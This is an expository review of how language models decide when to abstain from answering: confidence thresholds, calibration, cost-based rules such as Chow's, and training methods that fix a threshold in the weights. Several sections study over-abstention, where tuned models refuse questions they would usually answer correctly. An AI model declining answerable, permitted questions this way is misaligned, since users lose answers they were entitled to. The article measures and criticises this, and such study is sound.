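# Abstention thresholds in language models, fixed in training or adjustable at inference

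## Answering, abstaining and the place of the threshold

Large language models give some wrong answers, and these often read as fluently as right ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and one way to reduce them is to let the model decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, when "I don't know" would have been a better answer each time.

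Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is likely to be wrong. The literature often uses the word more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts any refusal to answer as abstention, including the refusal of requests that could do harm. Declining a harmful request is better called refusal, because the decision doesn't depend on how likely the model is to be right. A model may know how to pick a lock, for example, whether or not it should explain how.

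A model that can abstain usually follows a threshold rule. It answers if its probability of being correct is above a threshold t and abstains if it is below. How high t should be depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which varies from one use to another. Honesty training that fixes one threshold for all users can therefore leave some with too many abstentions and others with too many errors.

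### What a threshold buys and what it costs

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the theory of abstention to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who asked in 2010 how much coverage a classifier must give up to reach a target accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017.

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, and the selective error rate, which many papers call risk, is the share that are wrong. The overall error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked, including those on which the model abstained. It equals coverage times the selective error rate, so it falls if the model answers more accurately or less often. A model that always abstains has an overall error rate of zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such a model's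 selective error rate is undefined, because there are no answers to divide by.

An invented example shows how these quantities change together. Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions, and its confidence is 95% on 20 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on 30. Suppose also that its confidence is accurate, so that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise for the other groups. With no threshold, the model answers every question and gets 19 + 24 + 12 + 9 = 64 right. As t rises, the model abstains on one group after another, starting with the least confident.

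| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | 36 | 0 | 100% | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70% | 79% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 43 | 7 | 50 | 50% | 86% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 80 | 20% | 95% | 1% |

Each increase in the threshold removes right answers along with wrong ones, because nothing distinguishes the individual errors within a group. Each step also removes more right answers per wrong one than the last. Going from no threshold to 0.5 removes 21 wrong answers and 9 right ones. Going on to 0.75 removes 8 wrong and 12 right, and going on to 0.9 removes 6 wrong and 24 right, or four right answers lost for each error avoided. Someone checking a drug dose might accept that last trade, but someone settling an argument about a film would not.

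The threshold t sets the minimum probability of being right for each answer, so the average accuracy the user gets is higher than t. At t = 0.75, the model in the example is right on 86% of the questions it answers. Suppose an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on the model, wants 85% of the answers to be right and sets t = 0.85, mistaking the threshold for the average. The model then abstains on the whole 80% group, including 24 questions it would have answered correctly, although t = 0.75 would already have met the target.

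If a model's confidence scores are accurate, raising the threshold t can never lower selective accuracy. Real models' scores are imperfect, but raising t still usually improves selective accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking project, warns that this improvement isn't guaranteed. For example, if a model's most confident answers were popular misconceptions, its selective accuracy would fall as t rose.

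The same trade appears in published results. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its share of correct answers was two points lower and its share of wrong answers 49 points lower, a much better trade than any step in the invented example. Part of the difference may come from how well each model answers, since the comparison is between two models rather than one model at two thresholds. gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

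No single score can show which of two models abstains better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bold one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model has the lower overall error rate (0.05% against 8%), but the bold one has the higher overall accuracy (72% against 4.95%), because overall accuracy counts abstentions as mistakes while the overall error rate counts them as correct answers. The bold model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at matched coverage, adjusting one until it answers the same share of questions as the other and then checking which makes fewer errors.

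Abstention methods need to be compared at matched coverage because withholding answers at random also lowers the overall error rate. Using a coin flip to decide whether to answer each of the 100 questions would cut the wrong answers from 36 to about 18, and the right ones from 64 to about 32. The threshold of 0.75 also leaves 50 answers, but 43 are right and 7 are wrong. Using the confidence figures therefore yields about eleven more correct answers than withholding at random.

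Over-abstention is abstaining on questions that the model would have answered correctly often enough for the purpose at hand. Published measures tend to leave out the purpose. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measures over-abstention as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, and the survey by Wen and colleagues lists much the same fraction as over-conservativeness. This share is easy to count, but it can include questions that have a known answer and that the model would usually get wrong.

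A case from Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, a benchmark of questions about the video game Minecraft, shows the difference. They tested two models that other researchers had tuned to abstain, Trust-Align 3B and Trust-Align 7B, and both attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions. On the questions that the 7B model skipped, the untuned model behind it scored 52%, with half marks for partly correct answers. For the 3B model the figure was 43%. By the published measure all of these abstentions are faults. Taken as a block, though, the 7B model's missing answers are barely worth having at t = 0.5 and not at all at t = 0.75. (Trust-Align's training taught it to answer only from supplied documents, whereas the benchmark also accepts answers from memory, so the test was not the one its makers had in mind.)

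### Calibration and discrimination

The confidence figures in the invented example were assumed to be accurate, but a real system has to estimate them. It does this with a confidence score, a number attached to each answer that should track the answer's probability of being correct. These scores can have the wrong values or rank the answers in the wrong order.

Calibration concerns the values. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, call a score calibrated if answers with confidence p are correct with probability p:

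Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. A perfect ranking gets 1. Ties count as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) sets out, so a score that never varies gets 0.5. The confidence figures in the invented example give 1,837 wins out of 64 × 36 = 2,304 possible pairs,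 an AUROC of about 0.80.

If the model instead of those figures reported 64% confidence on every question, its calibration error would be zero, because it gets 64 of the 100 right. But the score would be useless for choosing which questions to answer. Any t below 0.64 would let through all 100 answers, including the 36 errors, and any t above it would block them all. An operator who wanted only 50 answers would have to choose them at random. This is why Finlay and colleagues report AUROC alongside calibration error.

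Real models do produce scores of this kind. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) examines two small models that take images as well as text. When one of them, Qwen2-VL, was asked to state its confidence in words on clean images, it gave nearly the same figure every time, and the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. A signal from inside the same model reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the same predictions, yet the two looked identical on a standard calibration plot.

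The opposite fault is scores that rank answers well but have the wrong values. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) points out that a model could have a perfect AUROC and never report a confidence above 0.001. In the invented example, suppose the four groups had scores of 99%, 97%, 95% and 92% instead of 95%, 80%, 60% and 30%. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a user who sets t = 0.9 and expects one error now gets all 100 answers, 36 of them wrong. This fault is easier to fix than the other. Someone with labelled questions from the intended use can find that the threshold should be 98% and set it there, whereas no threshold can help when every answer has a score of 64%.

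### In the weights, in the prompt, in the software

A developer, meaning whoever trains the model, can build the rule into the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The training rewards "I don't know" over a wrong answer and produces a fixed policy, meaning an answer-or-abstain rule with one threshold, which often nobody has written down as a number. Zhang and colleagues observe that such a model is a single point on a graph of risk against coverage. Moving the point takes more training, which only the developer can do if the model is closed. If the weights are public, an operator who has the data and the hardware can do it too. The end user, who asks the questions, cannot change the policy. Retraining may not move the point much either. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one such method, TruthRL, with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage barely changed.

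The threshold can also be stated in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each question. Kalai and colleagues propose an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An operator can put this threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and an end user can type one into the question itself. Changing the threshold only requires editing a sentence, so it can differ from one question to the next. Kalai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for stating t, which is that one model may then be the best at every threshold, whereas no single model is best in general when t is unstated, apart from one that is always correct. However, the model has to apply the rule itself, and no other part of the system checks that it did. The request for Kalai's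 birthday also included a condition, though a loose one, and still produced three wrong dates.

An external threshold sits in ordinary software between the model and the reader. The model drafts an answer every time, a second step attaches a confidence score, and the program shows the answer if the score is above t and an abstention if it is not. Whoever runs the software, normally the operator, can change t without retraining the model or relying on it to follow an instruction. The operator can also keep different values for different customers or let end users adjust the setting themselves. Varying t produces a curve of risk against coverage for the same model, whereas a fixed policy gives a single point. This arrangement needs a score that separates correct answers from incorrect ones and a sensible way to choose t. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction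 in Language Models* (2026) treats that choice as the central problem, with the goal of keeping errors under a limit while answering as much as possible.

A system can combine these arrangements, but software that filters the model's answers cannot restore any that the model withheld. If training has fixed the model in the example at t = 0.5, an operator who needs 0.9 can still filter the 70 answers down to 20. If training has fixed it at 0.9, a user who would have accepted 0.5 gets 19 correct answers instead of 55, and no later setting can recover the other 36.

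## How the cost of an error sets the threshold

The threshold can be calculated from the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p. The expected score is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

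Abstaining scores 0 for certain, so answering is better whenever (1 + λ)p − λ is above 0, which means

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The fraction on the right is the threshold t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way and rearranges the formula to get λ = t/(1 − t). If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, λ is 1 and t is 0.5. Penalties of 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. At the threshold, gains and losses cancel. With a penalty of 9, if nine of ten answers given at 90% confidence are right, they gain nine points and the wrong one loses nine. The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 1, reaching 99 at t = 0.99 and 999 at t = 0.999.

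This rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked it out for machines that had to read printed characters despite worn type and electrical noise. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow gave each outcome a weight and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost, and also for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with being the first to formally analyze the problem, and researchers now call the result Chow's rule.

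Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, added that the error rate can be calculated from how rejections change with the threshold. In the 100-question example, raising t from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 20 abstentions at 60% confidence, and about eight of those withheld answers would have been wrong. An operator with accurate confidence scores could therefore estimate a system's errors without marking any answers.

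### When abstaining has a cost of its own

Abstentions are not always free. The user may have to wait for an answer, or a specialist may have to spend time finding one. If each abstention costs a points, answering is better whenever (1 + λ)p − λ is above −a, and the threshold becomes

t = (λ − a)/(1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering falls as the abstention penalty, a, rises. When the error penalty, λ, is 9 points, raising a from 0 to 2 points lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer.

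Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put these costs in dollars. Their price of error is what the organisation deploying a model would pay to avoid one mistake, and their price of abstention is what it would pay to avoid one unanswered question. They suggest more than $100 per error for medical note-taking and perhaps $1 for search on a shopping site. They also price computing and delay, but if those are small the threshold is

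t = 1 − (price of an abstention ÷ price of an error)

In their medical diagnosis example, they assume an average malpractice payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, two thirds of lawsuits arising from real errors, and one error per 100 diagnoses. This comes to $333 per error, although they also give their estimate as about $1,000. If a referral to a specialist costs $50, the threshold is 0.85 at the lower figure and 0.95 at the higher one. Both figures count only what the doctor or insurer pays. Most patients harmed by an error never sue, so including their harm would raise both the cost per error and the threshold.

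If the specialist gets 5% of the referred questions wrong, abstaining costs $50 plus 5% of the cost of an error, which lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80. The same calculation applies when the question goes to a larger model instead of a person. Doctors use similar thresholds to decide when to treat a suspected disease.

### Penalising errors or rewarding abstentions

Kalai and colleagues propose benchmark instructions that set a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. They point out that some exams for people, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalised wrong answers, and that partial credit for a blank would be equivalent. For a threshold of t, that credit is t points. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the expected score from answering is p, the probability of being right, so answering is better than leaving a blank when p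 is above t.

Two steps of arithmetic turn the penalty into the credit.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |
| Multiply everything by 1 − t | 1 − t | −t | 0 |
| Add t to everything | 1 | 0 | t |

Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected score, because each applies the same change to the scores for all three outcomes. At t = 0.9, the penalty version gives 1 for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, while the credit version gives 1, 0 and 0.9. He and colleagues move towards the middle row as training proceeds, because the penalty in the top row grows without limit as t approaches 1 and can make training unstable.

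The preprint by Kalai and colleagues contains a slip that shows why it helps to check the conversion. It pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 implies a threshold of two thirds, so the two figures give opposite advice about an answer with 70% confidence. (Whether a model that reads such figures in a prompt acts on them is a separate matter.)

At t = 0 an error scores no lower than an abstention, so the best policy is to guess every time. Ordinary accuracy scoring works this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

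### Four policies under three penalties

The table below scores the policies from the 100-question example using the penalty version, with abstentions scoring 0. With no threshold, for example, the model gets 64 right and 36 wrong, so at λ = 3 it scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

| Policy | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 28 | −44 | −260 |
| t = 0.5 | **40** | 10 | −80 |
| t = 0.75 | 36 | **22** | −20 |
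| t = 0.9 | 18 | 16 | **10** |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each threshold gives the best score only at the penalty it was set for, which is the basic argument against training one fixed threshold into a model for everyone. If a developer fixes t at 0.9, users with λ = 9 get their best score, but users with λ = 1 get 18 points instead of 40. Fixing t at 0.5 gives the λ = 1 users their best score but leaves the λ = 9 users at −80.

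The threshold doesn't have to be exactly right, though. The example has only four levels of confidence, so the policy with t = 0.9 is the best of the five for any penalty between 4 and 19. A fixed threshold does little harm if its users' penalties are close together, but a lot if some users are settling bets and others are checking medication doses.

If a developer can use only one threshold, the policy with the best average across the three penalties depends on the scoring rule. Under the penalty version, t = 0.9 is best, with an average of 14.7 against 12.7 for t = 0.75. Under the credit version, t = 0.75 is best, with 78.8 against 76.3 for t = 0.9. The two versions always rank policies the same way for a single user with a single threshold, but they can rank averages differently because the penalty version gives much more weight to users for whom errors are more serious. Choosing a scale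 for the average therefore means deciding how much those users should count.

Always abstaining is the baseline because it scores 0 at every penalty and needs no model. A policy with a negative score is worse than having no system, and at λ = 9 this is true of three of the four policies that give answers. A policy with R right answers and W wrong ones scores R − λW, which is positive exactly when its selective accuracy is above λ/(1 + λ). This is the same threshold that the rule applies to each answer.

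Real systems can fail this test even at a mild penalty. At λ = 1, where an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, the SimpleQA results given earlier come to −4 points per 100 questions for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini. A user who weighs errors this way would do slightly better with no answers to questions like these than with gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers.

If each abstention loses 2 points, the baseline of always abstaining falls from 0 to −200 on the 100 questions. At λ = 9, the other four policies score −260, −140, −120 and −150, in the order of the table. The best policy is t = 0.75 rather than t = 0.9, which fits the threshold of 0.7 that the formula gives for these penalties.

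### Harder cases

The cost of an error can differ between questions in the same domain. A pharmacy's customers may ask whether to take a tablet with food or how many tablets a small child can safely take, and a wrong answer to the second question could do more harm. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining, as a fraction of the cost of an error, varies from case to case, and the threshold varies with it.

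Using a different threshold for each penalty can raise the score considerably. Suppose that half the questions at each confidence level in the example have an error penalty of λ = 1 and the other half have λ = 9. The best single threshold gives a score of 14, while using 0.5 for the λ = 1 questions and 0.9 for the λ = 9 questions gives 25. But this requires a way to tell the two kinds of question apart. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for benchmarks to match each penalty to the likely harm. A system that cannot tell the questions apart should use the average penalty, which is 5 here and gives t = 0.83.

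Some wrong answers to a question can also be more harmful than others. A 5% chance of stating ten times the correct dose may be a better reason to abstain than a 10% chance of stating a dose that is slightly low. A threshold on the probability of being correct doesn't account for this difference. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) presents the general form of Chow's rule, which does, by comparing the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining.

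Some operators have a target for accuracy but no figure for how harmful an error is compared with an abstention. Franc and colleagues note that such figures can be hard to set when errors and abstentions do different kinds of harm. They show that the policy that answers the most questions while meeting an accuracy target still uses a confidence cutoff. The cutoff is no higher than the target, and if necessary the model chooses at random which questions exactly at the cutoff to answer. For a target of 90% in the 100-question example, the model should give all 20 answers with 95% confidence and a random 10 of the 30 with 80% confidence, which makes 27 of the 30 answers given right. A threshold of 0.9 would allow only the 20 answers with 95% confidence, and 95% of them are right.

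The target therefore yields ten more answers, eight right and two wrong. At λ = 9 those ten lose 10 points, which cancels everything the other 20 earned. The average still meets the target because the most reliable answers make up for the weaker ones. Anyone who can set a penalty for errors should use the threshold that follows from it, even if selective accuracy is then well above t.

Everything so far assumes that p is the true probability of being correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are never available in practice. Small calibration errors do the most damage in uses that need the strictest thresholds. By the formula of He and colleagues, the expected gain from an answer is (p − t)/(1 − t), so overstating p by one percentage point overstates the gain by 0.02 points at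 t = 0.5 and by a full point at t = 0.99. At t = 0.99, a model that reports 99.5% confidence but is right 98% of the time would appear to gain half a point per answer, when it would actually lose one point per answer on average.

Moving the threshold can correct for uniform overconfidence, but not for overconfidence that varies by topic. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 50 questions about drug names and 50 about doses, and is right on 95% of the names but only 75% of the doses. At λ = 9, answering every question scores −50 and abstaining on every question scores 0. Answering only the name questions would score 25, but no single threshold can select them because both groups have the same reported confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers for satellite and other remote-sensing images, addresses this kind of problem by giving each class its own threshold. It finds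 that this gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections than Chow's rule when the probabilities are inaccurate.

The last case is a user who can easily check the answer, for instance by running a piece of code or opening a cited page. Suppose each check takes k points off the user's score and catches every error, and that a user who catches an error is otherwise no worse off than after an abstention. Answering is then worth p − k, so the threshold is k. The error penalty doesn't affect the threshold because the user never acts on a wrong answer. If k is 0.1, the model in the example should answer all 100 questions, even at λ = 9. The user gets 64 right answers, loses 10 points to checking, and ends up with 54 points, compared with 10 points under a threshold of 0.9 and no checks.

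Most checks miss something. If a check catches only a share d of the errors, the threshold becomes

t = (k + λ(1 − d))/(1 + λ(1 − d))

With a checking cost of k = 0.1, an error cost of λ = 9 and nine errors in ten caught (d = 0.9), the threshold t is about 0.53. The same formula covers people who check only some of the time. If they check half the time and catch every error when they do, d is 0.5 and the average cost of checking is 0.05. The threshold then rises to about 0.83, close to the 0.9 that applies with no checking.

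## Abstention policies fixed in the weights

Training fixes a threshold whether or not the developer chooses one. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Like ordinary accuracy scoring, this implies a threshold of 0, so the model learns to answer every question. A developer who wants a higher threshold can train the model on examples of abstaining or deduct points for wrong answers.

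### Thresholds hidden in training labels

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples. To make the examples, the developer asks the model a set of questions and labels a question "unknown" if too few of its answers are correct. The developer then trains the model to say "I don't know" to the unknown questions and to answer the others. The cut-off for "too few", chosen during data preparation, acts as the abstention threshold. The best-known methods date from 2023 and used models that are now old.

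Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used the simplest rule. The model answered each training question once, and the question counted as certain if the answer matched the correct one and uncertain otherwise. In the main version, every question kept its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In another version, one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known" replaced the answer to each uncertain question.

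This rule has no explicit threshold, but it implies one of about 0.5. If the model gets 60% of a group of questions right, and the questions all look equally hard to it, then 60% of them are labeled "sure". A model that has learned this proportion and gives the more likely response will be sure of the whole group. If it gets only 40% right, it will be unsure of the whole group.

A variant called R-Tuning-U sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much they disagreed, and marked the most uncertain half of the questions. Its threshold depends on how hard the questions are. In the earlier 100-question example, the marked half would be the questions with 60% and 30% confidence, which puts the threshold between 60% and 80%. With an easier set of questions, the same rule would train the model to express uncertainty about answers that are nearly always right.

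Labels of this kind also can't help a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. OpenLLaMA-3B, the smallest model that Zhang, Diao and colleagues tuned, answered only 5.8% of the questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. It got 22% of those right, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, set an explicit cut-off. They sampled ten answers from Llama 2 Chat to each of 8,000 trivia questions. Their Absolute method counted a question as known if the share of right answers was at least τ. They set τ to 0.1, so one right answer in ten was enough. This threshold implies that a wrong answer does a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good, which is a very mild penalty for a method meant to make models more honest. The effective threshold is even lower, because a model that answers a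 question correctly only 7% of the time has about an even chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries.

Another of their methods, Multisample, is close to a test of a higher cut-off. It used all ten sampled answers as training examples and replaced only the wrong ones with "I don't know". By the same reasoning as for R-Tuning, this implies a threshold near 0.5. The original model got 74% of the test questions right. Per 100 test questions, Absolute withheld about 7 of those right answers and Multisample about 12. But Multisample also abstained on more of the questions that neither the original nor the tuned model got right, 68% compared with 48% for Absolute.

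The cut-off probably explains only part of the difference. Yang and colleagues also trained two versions that kept τ at 0.1 but stated a confidence level before each answer. These abstained on 59% and 61% of the questions that neither model got right, while withholding only slightly more right answers than Absolute. The form of the training examples therefore also changed the policy, so a developer who knows the cut-off still has to measure the resulting threshold.

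A developer can also shift the policy without using a cut-off. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced 2.5% of the responses with abstentions in the fine-tuning data for four open models. The models then abstained more often on questions with no known answer. Replacing responses with direct answers had the opposite effect. The researchers chose the examples by their estimated influence on abstention, and rewriting randomly chosen examples did much less. Even so, the result suggests that fine-tuning a model for another purpose may accidentally move its threshold. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to abstain.

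### Thresholds set by rewards

Reinforcement learning scores the responses a model tries and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the penalty for errors sets the abstention threshold. TruthRL, as He and colleagues point out, uses a penalty of λ = 1, which implies a threshold of 0.5.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) makes a similar conversion for a study by Jha and colleagues, which deducted one point per error and varied the points for abstaining from −0.95 to 0.3. These rewards correspond to penalties between 0.03 and 1.86, or thresholds between 0.025 and 0.65, so none of them would suit a user who needs 90% confidence.

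Each reward implies a best policy, but training may not reach it. As described earlier, TruthRL's coverage barely changed when other researchers altered its reward for abstaining. One possible cause is its training algorithm, GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers. This rescaling can remove the effect of the penalty's size, as He and colleagues show.

Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without that rescaling and trained a separate model for each of several penalties. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. Their main test used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must identify the liars from what the inhabitants say about each other. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven inhabitants. About a third of the puzzles were hard,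 with many nested conditions in the statements. The prompt always allowed "I don't know", and the penalty λ was 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20.

With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of λ = 1, 2 and 5, errors fell to around 2% or less. These models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones without seeing the difficulty labels. Errors fell below 1% with λ = 10, but with λ = 20 the model abstained on everything.

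(A caption in the paper's appendix gives an error rate of 10–15% for penalties of 10 and above, which cannot be right. The λ = 10 model scored 0.559 points per puzzle when each error lost 20 points, and no model could do that with more than about 2% of the puzzles wrong.)

Abstaining on everything scores 0 at λ = 20, while the λ = 10 model scored 0.559 at the same penalty. Training at λ = 20 therefore missed a better policy that the model could have learned. This probably happened because early in training the model often made mistakes or ran past the length limit, so most attempts lost points. Once a model stops answering, it also stops earning the rewards that would teach it which puzzles it can solve. The λ = 10 model nearly stopped answering too. About a quarter of the way through training it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

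Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Penalty λ | Implied t | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
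| 2 | 0.67 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 loses less than one right answer per 100 problems and avoids about five wrong ones. Just over one of those five comes from fewer badly formatted responses, which count as wrong. Raising λ from 5 to 10 loses 19 right answers and avoids 2.5 wrong ones, or nearly eight right answers lost for each error avoided. This last step is worthwhile only for users whose own penalty for an error is about 8 or more. The true error rates are somewhat lower than the table shows, because between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong were correct but written in a different notation.

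### Scoring each model at other penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model at every penalty to test whether a fixed policy suits only the penalty it was trained for. On the puzzles, the λ = 0 model scored highest when errors carried no penalty, with 0.837 points per puzzle, but it fell to −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The best model for each scoring penalty was usually one trained at or near that penalty.

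The pattern is weaker on MATH. The next table gives points per 100 problems, with the best score for each scoring penalty in bold. (It comes from a separate run with one attempt per problem, so the figures differ slightly from those above.)

| Model | Scored at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at λ = 0 | **89.0** | 78.1 | 67.1 | 34.4 | −20.2 |
| Trained at λ = 1 | 88.3 | **81.8** | **75.3** | 55.8 | 23.3 |
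| Trained at λ = 2 | 86.8 | 80.9 | 74.9 | **57.1** | 27.3 |
| Trained at λ = 5 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| Trained at λ = 10 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 51.6 | **39.2** |

The matching model scores highest in three of the five columns. In the other two, a model trained at a lower penalty beats it by 0.4 points (λ = 2) and 1.0 point (λ = 5). Gaps this small could easily come from randomness in training, which is how Mohamadi and colleagues explain similar exceptions on the puzzles. They also chose which version of each model to keep by its score on these same problems, so all the scores are probably a little too high.

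The model trained at λ = 1 (second row) scores within 1.3 points of the best model at every penalty from 0 to 5, so a developer whose users all fall in that range could give them this one fixed policy with almost no loss. At λ = 10, it scores 16 points below the model trained for that penalty. Giving everyone the λ = 10 model would be worse, because users with λ = 1 would lose 20 points and users with λ = 0 would lose 25.

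### Over-abstention

A fixed threshold causes over-abstention whenever it is higher than a user needs. On MATH, the λ = 10 model abstained at least half the time on 878 problems. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the λ = 0 model got 75% right and 25% wrong on those problems. If a user's penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 10, a hundred such answers would score about −171, so abstaining is correct. With λ = 1 they would score about 51, and the user loses those points when the model abstains. Answering and abstaining score the same at a penalty of about 3.

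Some abstentions are mistakes even at the penalty used in training. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles that the λ = 0 model usually solved and the λ = 10 model usually skipped. The λ = 0 model solved two of them in 86% and 88% of attempts, below the 91% threshold, so skipping them may have been right. It solved the other three in at least 98% of attempts, yet the λ = 10 model abstained on them in 69% to 78% of attempts. These are selected examples, and the λ = 10 model may have been worse at those puzzles, but it gave no wrong answers on the one puzzle for which its error rate is reported.

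The wording of the abstentions suggests that the models may have learned to stop when their reasoning gets long, which is an imperfect sign of being wrong. Of 44 abstentions that the researchers read, 59% mentioned time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long", and only 23% described the puzzle as too hard.

Over-abstention can get worse on new kinds of question. Yang and colleagues trained models on one set of trivia questions and tested them on another set of factual questions, Non-AmbigQA. Multisample abstained on 16% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly in the first set, and on 24% in the second. Absolute, with its much lower threshold, stayed at about 10% in both. The tuned versions abstained on 4% to 9% of 1,000 simple questions that the original model had written and answered correctly, and nearly all of those abstentions would be mistakes for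 any user. The two Trust-Align models described earlier are a more recent case of training that carried over badly.

A low threshold instead leads a model to answer questions it should decline. Yang and colleagues asked Absolute who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers that were too recent for it to know about. It abstained on 34% of them and made up authors for most of the rest.

### Labels that no longer fit the model

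Whether a question is "unknown" depends on which model is tested and when. Zhang, Diao and colleagues reported that before tuning, LLaMA-7B answered 27% of the MMLU test questions correctly and LLaMA-13B answered 41%. If a developer labelled questions like these with the smaller model and used the labels to train the larger one, at least 14 in every 100 would be marked unknown even though the larger model could answer them. Labels from a stronger model would mark some questions as known that a weaker model can't answer, and training the weaker model on them would teach it to guess.

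A model's own abstention labels can become outdated during fine-tuning, as it learns to answer questions they mark as unknown. Before tuning, LLaMA-13B got 42% right on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. After training with the version of R-Tuning that replaces answers with phrases like "It is not known", it answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right, or about 38 right and 6 wrong per 100 questions. A copy trained on the same questions with all the correct answers and no abstentions got 67 right and 33 wrong.

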